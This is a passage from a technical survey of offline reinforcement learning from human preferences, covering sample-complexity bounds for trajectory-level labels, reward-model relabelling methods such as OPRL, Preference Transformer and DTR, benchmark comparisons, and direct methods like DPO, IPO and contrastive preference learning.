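FREEHAND chooses SS. Including other rewards that fit the choices doesn't change this, because SS beats the log's average by 1 under all of them. If B is the true reward, the robot earns 3 when it could have earned 4, but it still beats the log's average of 2. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy does at least as well as the logged behaviour. The third stage is computationally hard in general, so they also describe an approximate version that works with ordinary gradient methods.

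To come within $\varepsilon$ of a target policy, FREEHAND needs a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{C_{\text{traj}}\,\kappa^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

multiplied by a term that grows slowly with the number of candidate rewards. The factor $\kappa$ depends on how nearly certain the owner's choices can be. The bound also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and, in its simplest form, that the learner knows how the surroundings respond to each action.

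$C_{\text{traj}}$ is the worst case, and a smaller set of candidate rewards can reduce it a lot. If the owner knows that going slow is worth the same at both steps, then $x=y=1$, and the log of SS and FF is enough to identify reward A.

Without that kind of knowledge, good coverage of single steps may not help at all. Zhan and colleagues prove this with an example that also fits the two-step robot. Suppose the log contains only SF and FS, in equal numbers, and the owner gives either 1 for each slow step or 1 for each fast step. Every logged delivery then scores 1 under both rewards, so every comparison is equally likely to go either way. But the best plan is SS under the first reward and FF under the second, and each plan has a state-action coefficient of only 2. A policy that takes $k$ slow steps on average loses $2-k$ under the first reward and $k$ under the second. These losses add up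 to 2, so the policy must lose at least 1 under one of the rewards, however many comparisons the owner makes.

Exact outcome labels wouldn't help in this example either, because they would all be 1. The difficulty arises because each label covers a whole trajectory.

### Why the source of the log matters

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, seem to prove the opposite. They start from trajectories with outcome labels and fit a reward for single steps so that the predicted rewards add up to each label. They then fill in the missing rewards and run an ordinary offline algorithm. With returns between 0 and 1, and leaving out a logarithmic term, the fitted reward misjudges a policy's expected return by at most about

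$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)}{n}}$$

for $n$ trajectories. This bound contains the state-action coefficient, not the trajectory one, and Jia and colleagues extend it to comparisons.

Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they make different assumptions about the log. The proof by Jia and colleagues assumes that a single Markov policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone, produced the log. The second action must then be independent of the first, given the middle state. In both the log of SS and FF and the lower bound's log of SF and FS, the first action determines the second, so no single Markov policy could have produced either log.

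To see what independence adds, suppose a fitted reward has these errors:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| First step | +1 | −1 |
| Second step | −1 | +1 |

The errors cancel on SS and FF, so even exact outcome labels for those deliveries wouldn't reveal them. They add up to 2 on SF and -2 on FS. Half of the deliveries in the coin-toss log are SF or FS, so the fit there would be visibly poor. A policy that ignores its earlier actions can't consistently choose later actions whose errors cancel the earlier ones.

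The same reasoning explains why long tasks don't require exponentially many trajectories. Suppose the fitted reward is wrong by $c$ at each of 20 steps, with a sign that depends on the action. On the target trajectory, the errors might all have the same sign and add up to $20c$. On trajectories with actions chosen by coin toss, they partly cancel, leaving a total of typically about $\sqrt{20}\,c$, or $4.5c$. The squared ratio of these totals is 20, whereas the trajectory coefficient is about a million. When the score is a sum over steps, the learner has to estimate about 20 differences between actions rather than a separate score for each of a million trajectories.

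Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, also assume one Markov behaviour policy. Their proof uses a sharper inequality from earlier work. If $g$ is the error on each step, then

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2\le H\,C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\ \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The left side is 4 for the errors in the table and the target SF. The right side is $2\times2\times2=8$ with the coin-toss log, so the inequality holds. The right side is 0 with the log of SS and FF, so the inequality fails.

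This assumption excludes some common datasets. A log that combines a slow controller with a fast one can violate it even if each controller is Markov, because the first action reveals which controller is running. The medium-expert datasets in D4RL combine two policies in this way. The owner could make the log Markov by adding the controller's name to the state. But SF would then require a fast action in the state "middle, slow controller", where the log has none, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ would become infinite.

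Text has a similar problem, because a language model's state is usually all the text so far, so each state has only one possible history. As Jia and colleagues point out, the two coefficients are then essentially the same, and their result gives no improvement.

An owner who can influence future logging has a simple remedy, which is to have the robot change pace midway on some deliveries. If it does so on one delivery in ten, and half of those changes are from slow to fast, SF makes up 5% of the log and its trajectory coefficient falls from infinity to 20.

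The basic method of Jia and colleagues fills in all the rewards from one fitted model, so the log must also cover every policy that the offline algorithm might return. Their pessimistic version needs the log to cover only the best policy.

### Step labels from new trials

Someone who can run new trials can also label a step in a recorded attempt by having a policy finish the task from that step several times and averaging the outcomes. Developers have used this method to train language models on mathematics. The label estimates $Q$ for the policy that finished the attempts, and Jia and colleagues prove that using $Q$ as a reward can lead to the wrong behaviour.

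Suppose the robot can either put the cup on a near table now, which earns 1, or carry it to a far table and put it down at the next step, which earns 0.6. If it chooses the near table, the $Q$ labels are 1 and then 0, for a total of 1. If it chooses the far table, the label is 0.6 at the first step, because that reward is still to come, and 0.6 again at the second, for a total of 1.2. An algorithm that adds up these labels will send the robot to the far table, even though the near table earns more.

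The advantage, $Q-V$, avoids this double counting. For a policy $\nu$ that always chooses the near table, the advantages add up to 0 for the near table and −0.4 for the far one, which is the right order. This works for every policy $\nu$, because

$$J(\pi)-J(\nu)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h A^\nu(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Maximising the summed advantages is therefore the same as maximising the return. But the estimates require new trials or an accurate simulator, and someone with only a log has neither.

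### The price of one label per trajectory

Ren and Xie work out how much extra data outcome labels require when the log comes from one Markov policy and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Each trajectory has one label between 0 and $H$, which may be noisy but is correct on average.

Their algorithm, OPAC, learns step rewards and a value function together. In each round, it looks for a pair that fits the outcome labels and roughly satisfies the Bellman equation. Among such pairs, it favours one that makes the current policy look poor compared with the logged actions, which is a form of pessimism. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's return, OPAC needs a number of trajectories of order

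$$\frac{H^4\,C_{\text{sa}}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

On the same scale, the bound from Jia and colleagues is of order $H^5C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$. OPAC's guarantee assumes that the candidate rewards include the true one. It also makes the strong assumption that the candidate value functions can represent the results of Bellman updates for every candidate reward.

Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can always succeed with fewer than order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. Their hard example is a chain with one state per step and two actions, in which the better action earns $\Delta$ more than the other. The logging policy picks each action with equal probability. Each trajectory is labelled either 0 or $H$, and a higher return only makes $H$ more likely.

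Suppose each trajectory has 20 steps and $\Delta=0.1$. One way to find the better action at a given step is to compare the average labels of trajectories that took each action there. The true difference is 0.1, but the labels jump between 0 and 20, so the standard error is about $20/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 40,000 trajectories. If each step had its own noisy label of 0 or 1, the standard error would be about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the same precision would take only 100 trajectories.

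The gap is smaller when each kind of label is measured on its own hardest task. Ren and Xie cite an earlier lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for step rewards, which must come from harder tasks than this chain. Outcome labels require $H$ times as many trajectories as that bound, or 20 times as many in a 20-step task.

Much of this extra data is needed because the labels are noisy. If every label in the chain were the exact return, finding the step rewards would mean solving linear equations with about 21 unknowns, and a few dozen varied trajectories would normally be enough. The $H^4$ bound is more relevant to outcomes such as whether a patient recovered, where luck strongly affects each label.

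### When every step has to succeed

So far, a trajectory's score has been a sum over its steps. Some outcomes work differently. A proof with one false step is not a proof, and a delivery fails if the robot drops the cup at any point. If $r_h$ is 1 when step $h$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the outcome is the product

$$r_1\times r_2\times\cdots\times r_H$$

For this kind of outcome, Ren and Xie prove that learning can take order $2^H$ trajectories, even if the surroundings are completely predictable and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is at most 2. In their bound, the expected loss is at least

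$$\tfrac14\big(1-n\,2^{1-H}\big)$$

where success is worth 1. Getting the loss below one eighth in a 20-step task therefore takes more than 262,144 trajectories.

The problem is like a lock with 20 two-way switches. If the log contains random settings, only about one in a million opens the lock, and the failures all look the same. Comparisons don't help, because someone who cares only about opening the lock has no reason to prefer one failure to another. With a correct pass or fail label for each switch, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination. A label giving the number of correct switches would again be a sum over steps, so much less data would be needed.

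A better log can also avoid the problem. If the logger sets each switch correctly 95% of the time, 36% of attempts succeed, and a robot can copy the successful ones. Ren and Xie also identify outcome rules other than sums that can be learned from a reasonable amount of data. The main conditions are that different step rewards lead to measurably different outcomes in the log, and that the Bellman update preserves those differences.

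### What near-certain choices cost

The bounds for comparisons contain another factor, which can be larger than all the rest. The factor $\kappa$ measures how hard it is to estimate large score gaps from choices, using the slope of the logistic curve where it is flattest. If scores can differ by up to $R$, then

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{\sigma(R)\,(1-\sigma(R))}=e^{R}+2+e^{-R}$$

FREEHAND's data requirement contains $\kappa^2$. Ren and Xie's version of OPAC for comparisons replaces the fit to outcome labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, and its main extra factor is $1+2\kappa$ when scores and returns use the same units:

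| Score range $R$ | How often the best delivery beats the worst | $\kappa$ | FREEHAND's factor | OPAC's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 | 11 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 23,000 | 300 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 490 million | 44,000 |
| 20 | almost always | 490 million | $2.4\times10^{17}$ | 970 million |

FREEHAND's bound grows with $\kappa^2$, which probably overstates the number of comparisons needed, since measuring a single score gap directly takes a number proportional to $\kappa$. The exponential growth with the score range is harder to avoid. Jia and colleagues regard it as a basic property of the Bradley-Terry model, and their own bound for comparisons grows even faster with the range.

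This growth also limits the 2026 result for comparisons. Ren and Xie say that the result depends on $H$ in the same way as for outcome labels, apart from constants from the preference model. But those constants depend on the range of returns, which can grow with $H$. If each step can add 1 to the score and people judge as decisively as before, a 20-step task has a score range of 20 and a factor of 970 million.

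Less decisive judges reduce this factor, but only up to a point, because very noisy choices also contain little information. For a 20-step task with returns from 0 to 20, OPAC's factor is lowest, at about 1,800, when judges prefer the best delivery to the worst 92% of the time. It rises to about 4,100 if they prefer the best only 73% of the time, and to about 180,000 if they prefer it 99.995% of the time.

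Asking people to compare single actions can keep the range of scores small. Zhan and colleagues also analyse comparisons between two actions in the same state, where $\kappa$ depends on the largest advantage rather than the score of a whole trajectory. If every advantage is between −2 and 2, $\kappa$ is at most 9.5, however long the task is. In the two-step case, the owner could say whether slow or fast is better at the middle state, which would separate reward A from reward B. However, the analysis relies on the same assumption as the regret model, that people judge an action by how well the robot could do after taking it.

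## Learning a reward from comparisons and labelling the data with it

Most practical methods fit a reward model to the comparisons, use it to fill in a reward for every step of the log, and then run an ordinary offline algorithm as if those rewards were real. Researchers call the middle step *relabelling*. FREEHAND instead plans for the worst reward that fits the comparisons.

### Choosing which clips to compare

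Shin and colleagues built a complete version of this procedure, called OPRL. The person only watches recordings, so nobody has to run the robot during training. For the cup robot, it would work like this:

1. Cut the log into short segments and ask the owner to compare a few random pairs.
2. Train seven reward models on the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, each from a different random starting point.
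3. Search many other pairs for the one on which the models disagree most.
4. Ask the owner about that pair, add the answer to the data and train the models further. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the questions run out.
5. Label every transition in the log with the predicted reward, and run an offline algorithm such as advantage-weighted regression.

If a share $p$ of the models prefers the first segment, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$. A pair that splits the seven models four to three scores 0.24, and a unanimous one scores 0. This measure ignores how confident each model is. Two nearly identical deliveries can split the models evenly if each model gives its favourite a 51% chance, although the owner's answer would be worth little. Shin and colleagues also tried *information gain*, which takes confidence into account:

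$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is model $i$'s probability that the first segment is preferred, $\bar p$ is the average over all $M$ models, and $H$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits. The gain is 0.71 bits if half the models give 95% and half give 5%, but about 0.0003 bits if half give 51% and half give 49%.

Shin and colleagues tested OPRL in the Maze2D mazes. A program made the comparisons, always preferring the segment with the higher true return. Scores were scaled so that training on the true reward gives 100 and a random policy gives 0. In the small maze, OPRL scored 93.5 when it chose pairs by disagreement, using 10 comparisons according to the paper's results or 15 according to its discussion. Training on a constant reward would score only 13, so the comparisons helped. In the medium maze, OPRL scored 86.4 with 15 comparisons.

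Whether choosing the pairs helped is less clear. Random pairs scored 78.2 and 71.6 in the two mazes, but each figure averages only three runs. When Shin and colleagues gave less weight to extreme runs, the lead of pairs chosen by disagreement over random pairs narrowed to 96.2 against 89.5 in one maze and 91.4 against 90.6 in the other. With conservative Q-learning in place of advantage-weighted regression, random pairs did better in both mazes, by 87.0 to 54.8 and 41.1 to 33.1.

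Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot in which six people taught the program a goal in the medium maze. Retraining the models between questions took too long, so each person compared 100 random pairs, and the program then picked 15 of the 600 pooled answers to learn from. This didn't reduce the participants' work, since they had already answered every question. The resulting policy scored 122.6 before scaling, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Fifteen answers picked at random scored 122.5, so the selection made no difference to performance.

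On the scale used above, 122.6 converts to about 87, almost the same as the 86.4 from the program's labels. People's answers were therefore good enough for this task, though people have little to disagree about when the goal in a maze is fixed. All six people also taught the ball to circle an open maze counter-clockwise, which no complete recording showed.

In another test, the log held 1,000 recordings of a cart moving at random with a pole hinged to it. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 steps out of 200. After training on comparisons that favoured balancing, the policy kept it upright and in view for 111 steps, although it had only short stretches of lucky balancing to learn from.

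### Steps whose value depends on other steps

OPRL's reward model predicts each reward from the current state and action, but a person may judge a step by what came before it. Preference Transformer, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores a segment $\sigma$ as

$$u(\sigma)=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r(s_{\le t},a_{\le t})$$

A transformer computes each reward $\hat r$ from all the steps up to that point. Another layer uses the whole segment to set the weights $w_t$, so a few decisive moments can account for most of the score. For the robot with two arms, this model could reward using the left arm at the table only if the robot had used the right arm at the counter. But if the offline algorithm's $Q$ takes only the current state and action, it can't distinguish the two histories and will average the reward over them.

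Kim and colleagues reported that their method scored 84.5 on the medium-replay hopper log with human labels, compared with 11.6 for an ordinary reward model. When Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran both methods with their own code in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kim's method scored 77.4 and the ordinary reward model 64.3. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from implementation details, and Gao and colleagues name reward normalisation as one that matters.

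Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found a further problem with long recordings. They plotted the predicted rewards for a hopper that fell after 712 steps. The ordinary model's rewards followed the jumps, the landings and the fall. Preference Transformer's rewards barely reflected these events and instead repeated every 200 steps for most of the episode. Tu and colleagues suspect this is because people had compared 200-step segments, so the transformer had never processed anything longer. Cutting a long recording into 200-step pieces gives the transformer input of a familiar length, but the pattern restarts with each piece.

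Luck in the comparisons can also distort the learned reward. Suppose a thrown cup lands upright one time in ten, while a careful slide always gives an acceptable result. If the comparisons happen to include many lucky throws, an ordinary reward model may give the throw part of the credit for the upright landing, and so rate throwing above sliding. Gao and colleagues trained models on a small gamble of this kind 500 times. Every model predicted all the preference labels correctly, but the ordinary model overrated the gamble in almost half the runs.

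Their remedy, *hindsight preference learning*, makes the reward for a step depend on what happened next. A neural network compresses the next $k$ steps into a short summary $z$, and the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to sums of $r(s,a,z)$. To label the log, the method averages over the futures that tend to follow that step:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim f(z\mid s,a)}\big[r(s,a,z)\big]$$

The distribution $f$, which gives the probability of each outcome, comes from the large unlabelled log, so the comparisons only have to establish how good each outcome is. If a throw has a 0.1 probability of landing the cup upright, worth 1, and a 0.9 probability of breaking it, worth −1, its label is $0.1-0.9=-0.8$. But these probabilities also depend on how the logged behaviour usually continued, so a good first move that the old controller tended to follow with bad ones will get a low label too.

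With human labels on four hopper and walker logs, hindsight preference learning averaged 90.0, Preference Transformer 80.6 and the ordinary model 77.7, all using implicit Q-learning. The gap was much larger on a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen, where hindsight preference learning scored 70.9 and the ordinary model 14.1. But ordinary reward models have scored far higher on the same pen log with other human labels. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPR*, got 57.2 from one with implicit Q-learning, and Tu and colleagues report 99.8 for a similar combination. Some of the improvement on this task may therefore come from a weak baseline.

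### Joining overrated pieces

An offline algorithm can also go wrong by joining pieces of different trajectories. Errors that cancel in the recorded trajectories, as in the log of SS and FF, can add up in a new combination. Tu and colleagues illustrate this with a step that is worth 2 but that the model scores at 3. With made-up numbers for the other steps, the cup robot's version might be:

| Route from the counter | In the log? | True return | Predicted return |
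|---|---|---|---|
| through the hallway to the table | yes | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| through the kitchen to the table | only as two separate pieces | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 |

An algorithm that learns $Q$ from these labels will choose the kitchen route. Ordinary pessimism doesn't prevent this, because the log contains both steps of that route. A Decision Transformer is more likely to copy the hallway delivery, which has the highest return of any complete delivery from the counter.

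Tu and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called DTR. It trains a Decision Transformer with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{DT}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t Q(s_t,\hat a_t)\Big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\eta}{\mathbb{E}\,|Q(s,a)|}$$

where $L_{\text{DT}}$ is the imitation loss and $\hat a_t$ is the transformer's action. The coefficient $\eta$ starts at zero and rises steadily during training. The policy therefore learns to copy high-return trajectories before it has much incentive to depart from them. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ keeps the balance the same if someone multiplies all the rewards by a constant.

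Because the robot receives no rewards while it is working, DTR lowers the target return by a fixed amount per step. It tries five targets, from half to twice the highest return in the relabelled log, and takes the action with the highest $Q$ value.

DTR also changes the labels. Tu and colleagues found that their reward models predicted very similar rewards for different steps, which left the policy little to learn from. They therefore normalise each of three models' predictions before averaging them. Applying the same normalisation to the true rewards lowered performance considerably.

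Tu and colleagues tested these ideas with crowd-sourced labels for nine hopper, walker and half-cheetah logs:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer on learned rewards | 67.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning on learned rewards | 73.3 |
| Transformer with a constant $\eta$ and no normalisation | 78.3 |
| DTR | 82.9 |

Relying mostly on imitation gave the lowest score, so discouraging joining altogether is not enough. The implicit Q-learning figure comes from another team's experiments, so that comparison is less exact than the others.

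### Mistakes that a policy can exploit

A policy trained on predicted rewards is drawn to states where the prediction is too high, in the same way that overestimated values drew the cup robot to throws. This is *overoptimisation*, and it gets worse when there are few comparisons. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, reduce it by trusting the future less where the estimates are uncertain. They train several reward models and a value function for each, then lower the discount at the steps where the $Q$ estimates vary most:

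$$\text{target}=\hat r+\hat\gamma\,V(s'),\qquad \hat\gamma=\begin{cases}\gamma_{\text{small}} & \text{if the variance is in the top } m\%\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A $\gamma_{\text{small}}$ of 0.7 to 0.8 and an $m$ of 30% worked best in their tests. If the predicted reward is 0.5 and the next state's value is 10, changing the discount from 0.99 to 0.8 lowers the target from 10.4 to 8.5. But if the next state's value is −10, the same change raises the target from −9.4 to −7.5. The method is therefore pessimistic only when values are positive. Yang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, but comparisons of equally long segments don't determine the reward's zero point, so the designer has to choose a suitable one.

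OPRIDE also chooses its questions differently. OPRL might ask whether it is worse to drop a cup on tiles or on carpet, because its models disagree, although a good policy would do neither. OPRIDE looks for the pair of trajectories that maximises

$$\big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\big|$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are value functions from two of the reward models. If $V_i$ gives the two trajectories 10 and 4 while $V_j$ gives them 5 and 9, the result is 10. If $V_j$ is simply 3 higher than $V_i$ on both, the result is 0, because the two agree about which trajectory is better and by how much.

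Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately on seven Meta-World tasks, with a budget of 10 comparisons per task. The averages here come from their scores for each task:

| Method | Average of seven tasks | Sweeping task |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 45.8 | 8.0 |
| Penalty on uncertain rewards, random pairs | 46.6 | 8.0 |
| Lower discount, random pairs | 58.1 | 28.7 |
| Lower discount, pairs chosen by disagreement | 56.8 | 18.2 |
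| Lower discount, pairs chosen by value (OPRIDE) | 83.5 | 78.5 |

As in the six-person pilot, choosing pairs by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Choosing them by value helped a great deal, though about 70% of that gain came from two of the seven tasks. Elsewhere, Yang and colleagues compare 83.5 for lowering the discount with 46.6 for penalising rewards, and argue that lowering the discount works better. The penalty's scores are identical to those for random pairs in the table, so the comparison seems to change how the pairs were chosen as well as the method. With random pairs in both cases, lowering the discount scores 11.5 points higher.

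They also ran the control that Li and colleagues recommend, training on rewards of zero. This scored 29.0 on the sweeping task, far below OPRIDE's 78.5. On a pushing task it scored 57.5, close to OPRIDE's 59.1 but far above Preference Transformer's 16.7 and OPRL's 10.6, so the rewards those two older methods learned for pushing were worse than rewards of zero.

### Getting more from each answer

Ranked lists can yield more information from the same number of questions. Yang and colleagues describe LiRE, a 2024 method by Choi and colleagues that builds such lists through a sequence of comparisons. Sorting 10 clips by inserting each one with a binary search takes at most 25 comparisons, and the finished list orders 45 pairs. The inferred pairs are reliable only if preferences are transitive. One careless answer can also put a clip in the wrong half of the list and reverse several pairs.

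Pang and colleagues change what the reward model learns from each answer. They use a *diffusion model*, a neural network that learns to predict the noise someone has added to an example and does so best for examples like those it trained on. For a state and action, they convert its error into a number between 0 and 1:

$$D(s,a)=\exp\!\big(-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\phi(s,a)\rVert^2\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\epsilon_\phi$ is the prediction. Training maximises

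$$\sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{winner}}\log D(s,a)+\sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{loser}}\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)$$

and the reward is the average of $-\log(1-D)$ over different amounts of noise. The Bradley-Terry loss needs only the winner's total to be higher, but this loss treats every step of the winning segment as good and every step of the losing one as bad.

Suppose a share $q$ of a step's appearances are in winning segments. If we ignore the noise, the loss is lowest when $D=q$, so the reward is $-\log(1-q)$, which is 0.69 for a step that wins half the time and 2.3 for one that wins 90% of the time. This reward is a function of the step's win rate, so it depends on which segments were used for comparison, just as the win rate of a whole delivery depends on the other deliveries. A good step can also get a low reward because the robot spilled the coffee later in the same segment.

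A second version gives the network a label for "preferred" or "not preferred" and compares its errors under the two labels. Pang and colleagues intend this to reflect that comparisons are relative, but the training objective still rewards the same share $q$. Both versions scored well in their experiments, though they say it is unclear why the approach beats the Bradley-Terry model.

### Crowd-sourced labels and scripted ones

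Many of these studies use a script to generate preference labels from the benchmark's hidden reward. The script always prefers the segment with the higher return, so its labels contain none of the contradictions or fatigue errors found in human labels. They also depend only on partial return, whereas human preferences seem to follow regret more closely. Gao and colleagues used human labels for some tasks and scripted labels for others, so differences in their results could come from either the labels or the tasks.

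Uni-RLHF, a 2024 platform and benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, makes a direct comparison possible. It supplies both crowd-sourced and scripted labels for the D4RL logs. Each hopper, walker and half-cheetah log has 2,000 comparisons of 200-step segments. Pang and colleagues list Uni-RLHF's own results beside those for the first version of their diffusion reward. The averages below are for nine logs, and TD3+BC is an offline algorithm that maximises $Q$ while staying close to the recorded actions:

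| Reward model and labels | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 78.3 | 81.6 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary, crowd | 50.4 | 73.3 | 51.9 |
| Ordinary, scripted | 50.9 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| Transformer, crowd | 55.6 | 69.1 | 71.8 |
| Transformer, scripted | 52.1 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Diffusion, crowd | 75.5 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Diffusion, scripted | 78.5 | 79.0 | 78.3 |

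With implicit Q-learning, human labels lowered the score by less than one point for every reward model. With TD3+BC, they lowered the ordinary model's score by 23 points but raised the transformer's by 8. Results for TD3+BC also varied a lot between runs. On the medium hopper log, the ordinary model with crowd labels averaged 48.0 with a standard deviation of 40.5. The choice of reward model and offline algorithm affected the scores more consistently than the source of the labels did.

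Human inconsistency may still do harm that these logs don't reveal, because they are a weak test of any reward, as Li and colleagues showed with wrong rewards. When Pang and colleagues trained their diffusion reward on only two comparisons per log, implicit Q-learning still averaged 64.8, compared with 76.9 for 50 comparisons and 78.8 for all 2,000. Two comparisons contain little information about what people want, so the recorded behaviour probably accounts for most of that 64.8.

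Scoring a policy by the designed reward is also questionable when the labels come from people. Tu and colleagues suggest that the way people prefer the half-cheetah to run may differ from the way that earns the most designed reward. A policy that follows people's preferences would then score lower.

In one test, Pang and colleagues used learned rewards to train PPO, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, in the simulator, so the policy could not rely on the log's recorded actions. With an ordinary reward model trained on the half-cheetah's medium-expert log, the robot's true return was −2,570, far worse than the −286 of a random policy. Training with the diffusion reward gave −184, and training with the true reward gave 1,819. Implicit Q-learning, which stays close to recorded actions, had scored about 91 on the same log with an ordinary reward model's labels, compared with 95 with the true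 reward.

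## Learning a policy from comparisons without reward labels

A policy trained on a learned reward can exploit that reward's errors, so several methods skip the reward model and train a policy or value function directly on the comparisons. Most of these methods still contain a quantity that functions as a reward. They differ in where it appears and in what they assume about how people choose.

### Direct preference optimization

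The best-known of these methods comes from language models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of training on human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

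Here $x$ is a request and $y$ a response. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. For any reward, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so it is too expensive to compute. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

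$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The last term is the same for both responses to a request, so it cancels. This leaves a loss in which the policy is the only unknown. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is how many times as likely the policy makes a response as the reference policy does. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, the loss is

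$$L=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 20% and response B 40%, people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and $\beta=0.5$. That preference rate corresponds to a score gap of 1, so training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4. A goes from half as likely as B to about 3.7 times as likely.

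Each update in direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. They also prove that DPO can represent any Bradley-Terry reward, apart from an amount that depends only on the request and doesn't affect the comparisons or the best policy. It therefore makes the same assumption about people as a reward model does. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on a learned reward in summarisation and dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler and more stable training.

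For the cup robot, the cancellation works only if both deliveries start in the same state. The derivation also assumes that the policy can choose any whole trajectory, which is true only if taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

### Identity preference optimization

If A wins every comparison with B, the loss above keeps falling as the ratio of A to B grows, so the policy can move far from the reference policy whatever the value of $\beta$. Azar and colleagues proposed *identity preference optimization* in 2023 to prevent this. It skips the Bradley-Terry step and maximises the win rate itself, minus the same KL penalty. The loss becomes

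$$\left(\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

If A wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with B, the two kinds of target average out, and the difference between the logarithms settles at $(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the two methods multiply the ratio of A to B by very different amounts:

| How often A beats B | Direct preference optimization | Identity preference optimization |
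|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 1.26 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.57 |
| 100% | no limit | 1.65 |

Identity preference optimization scores each response by its average win rate against the responses in the data, although it doesn't assume that win rates come from hidden scores. Adding a slightly worse copy of one delivery can therefore still change which delivery ranks first, as it did with X, Y and Z.

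### Contrastive preference learning

Clips of a robot often start in different states, so the term with $Z$ doesn't cancel. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, get around this by starting from the regret model, which Knox and colleagues found to fit people's choices better than partial return. If $A^*$ is the optimal advantage, the chance that a person prefers segment $\sigma^+$ to $\sigma^-$ is

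$$P=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^tA^*(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^tA^*(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

They then use a form of reinforcement learning that pays a small bonus, of strength $\alpha$, for unpredictable actions. The best policy in that setting satisfies

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

Replacing each advantage with $\alpha\log\pi$ gives a loss that contains only the policy. For example, a policy might give the two actions in the winning clip probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and those in the losing clip 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.4 and 0.1. With $\alpha=1$ and no discounting, the model predicts that the person prefers the winning clip with probability $0.4/(0.4+0.1)$, or 80%.

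This also removes the unknown constant that is a problem for reward models. The policy's probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and adding the same nonzero amount to every $\alpha\log\pi$ would change that sum. Hejna and colleagues prove that the learned policy is always optimal for some reward, and that with unlimited judgements based on regret, the method recovers the best policy for the person's own reward. The method assumes that people judge by regret and that the designer knows how heavily they discount the future. Direct preference optimization is the special case in which each clip has one step and both clips start in the same state.

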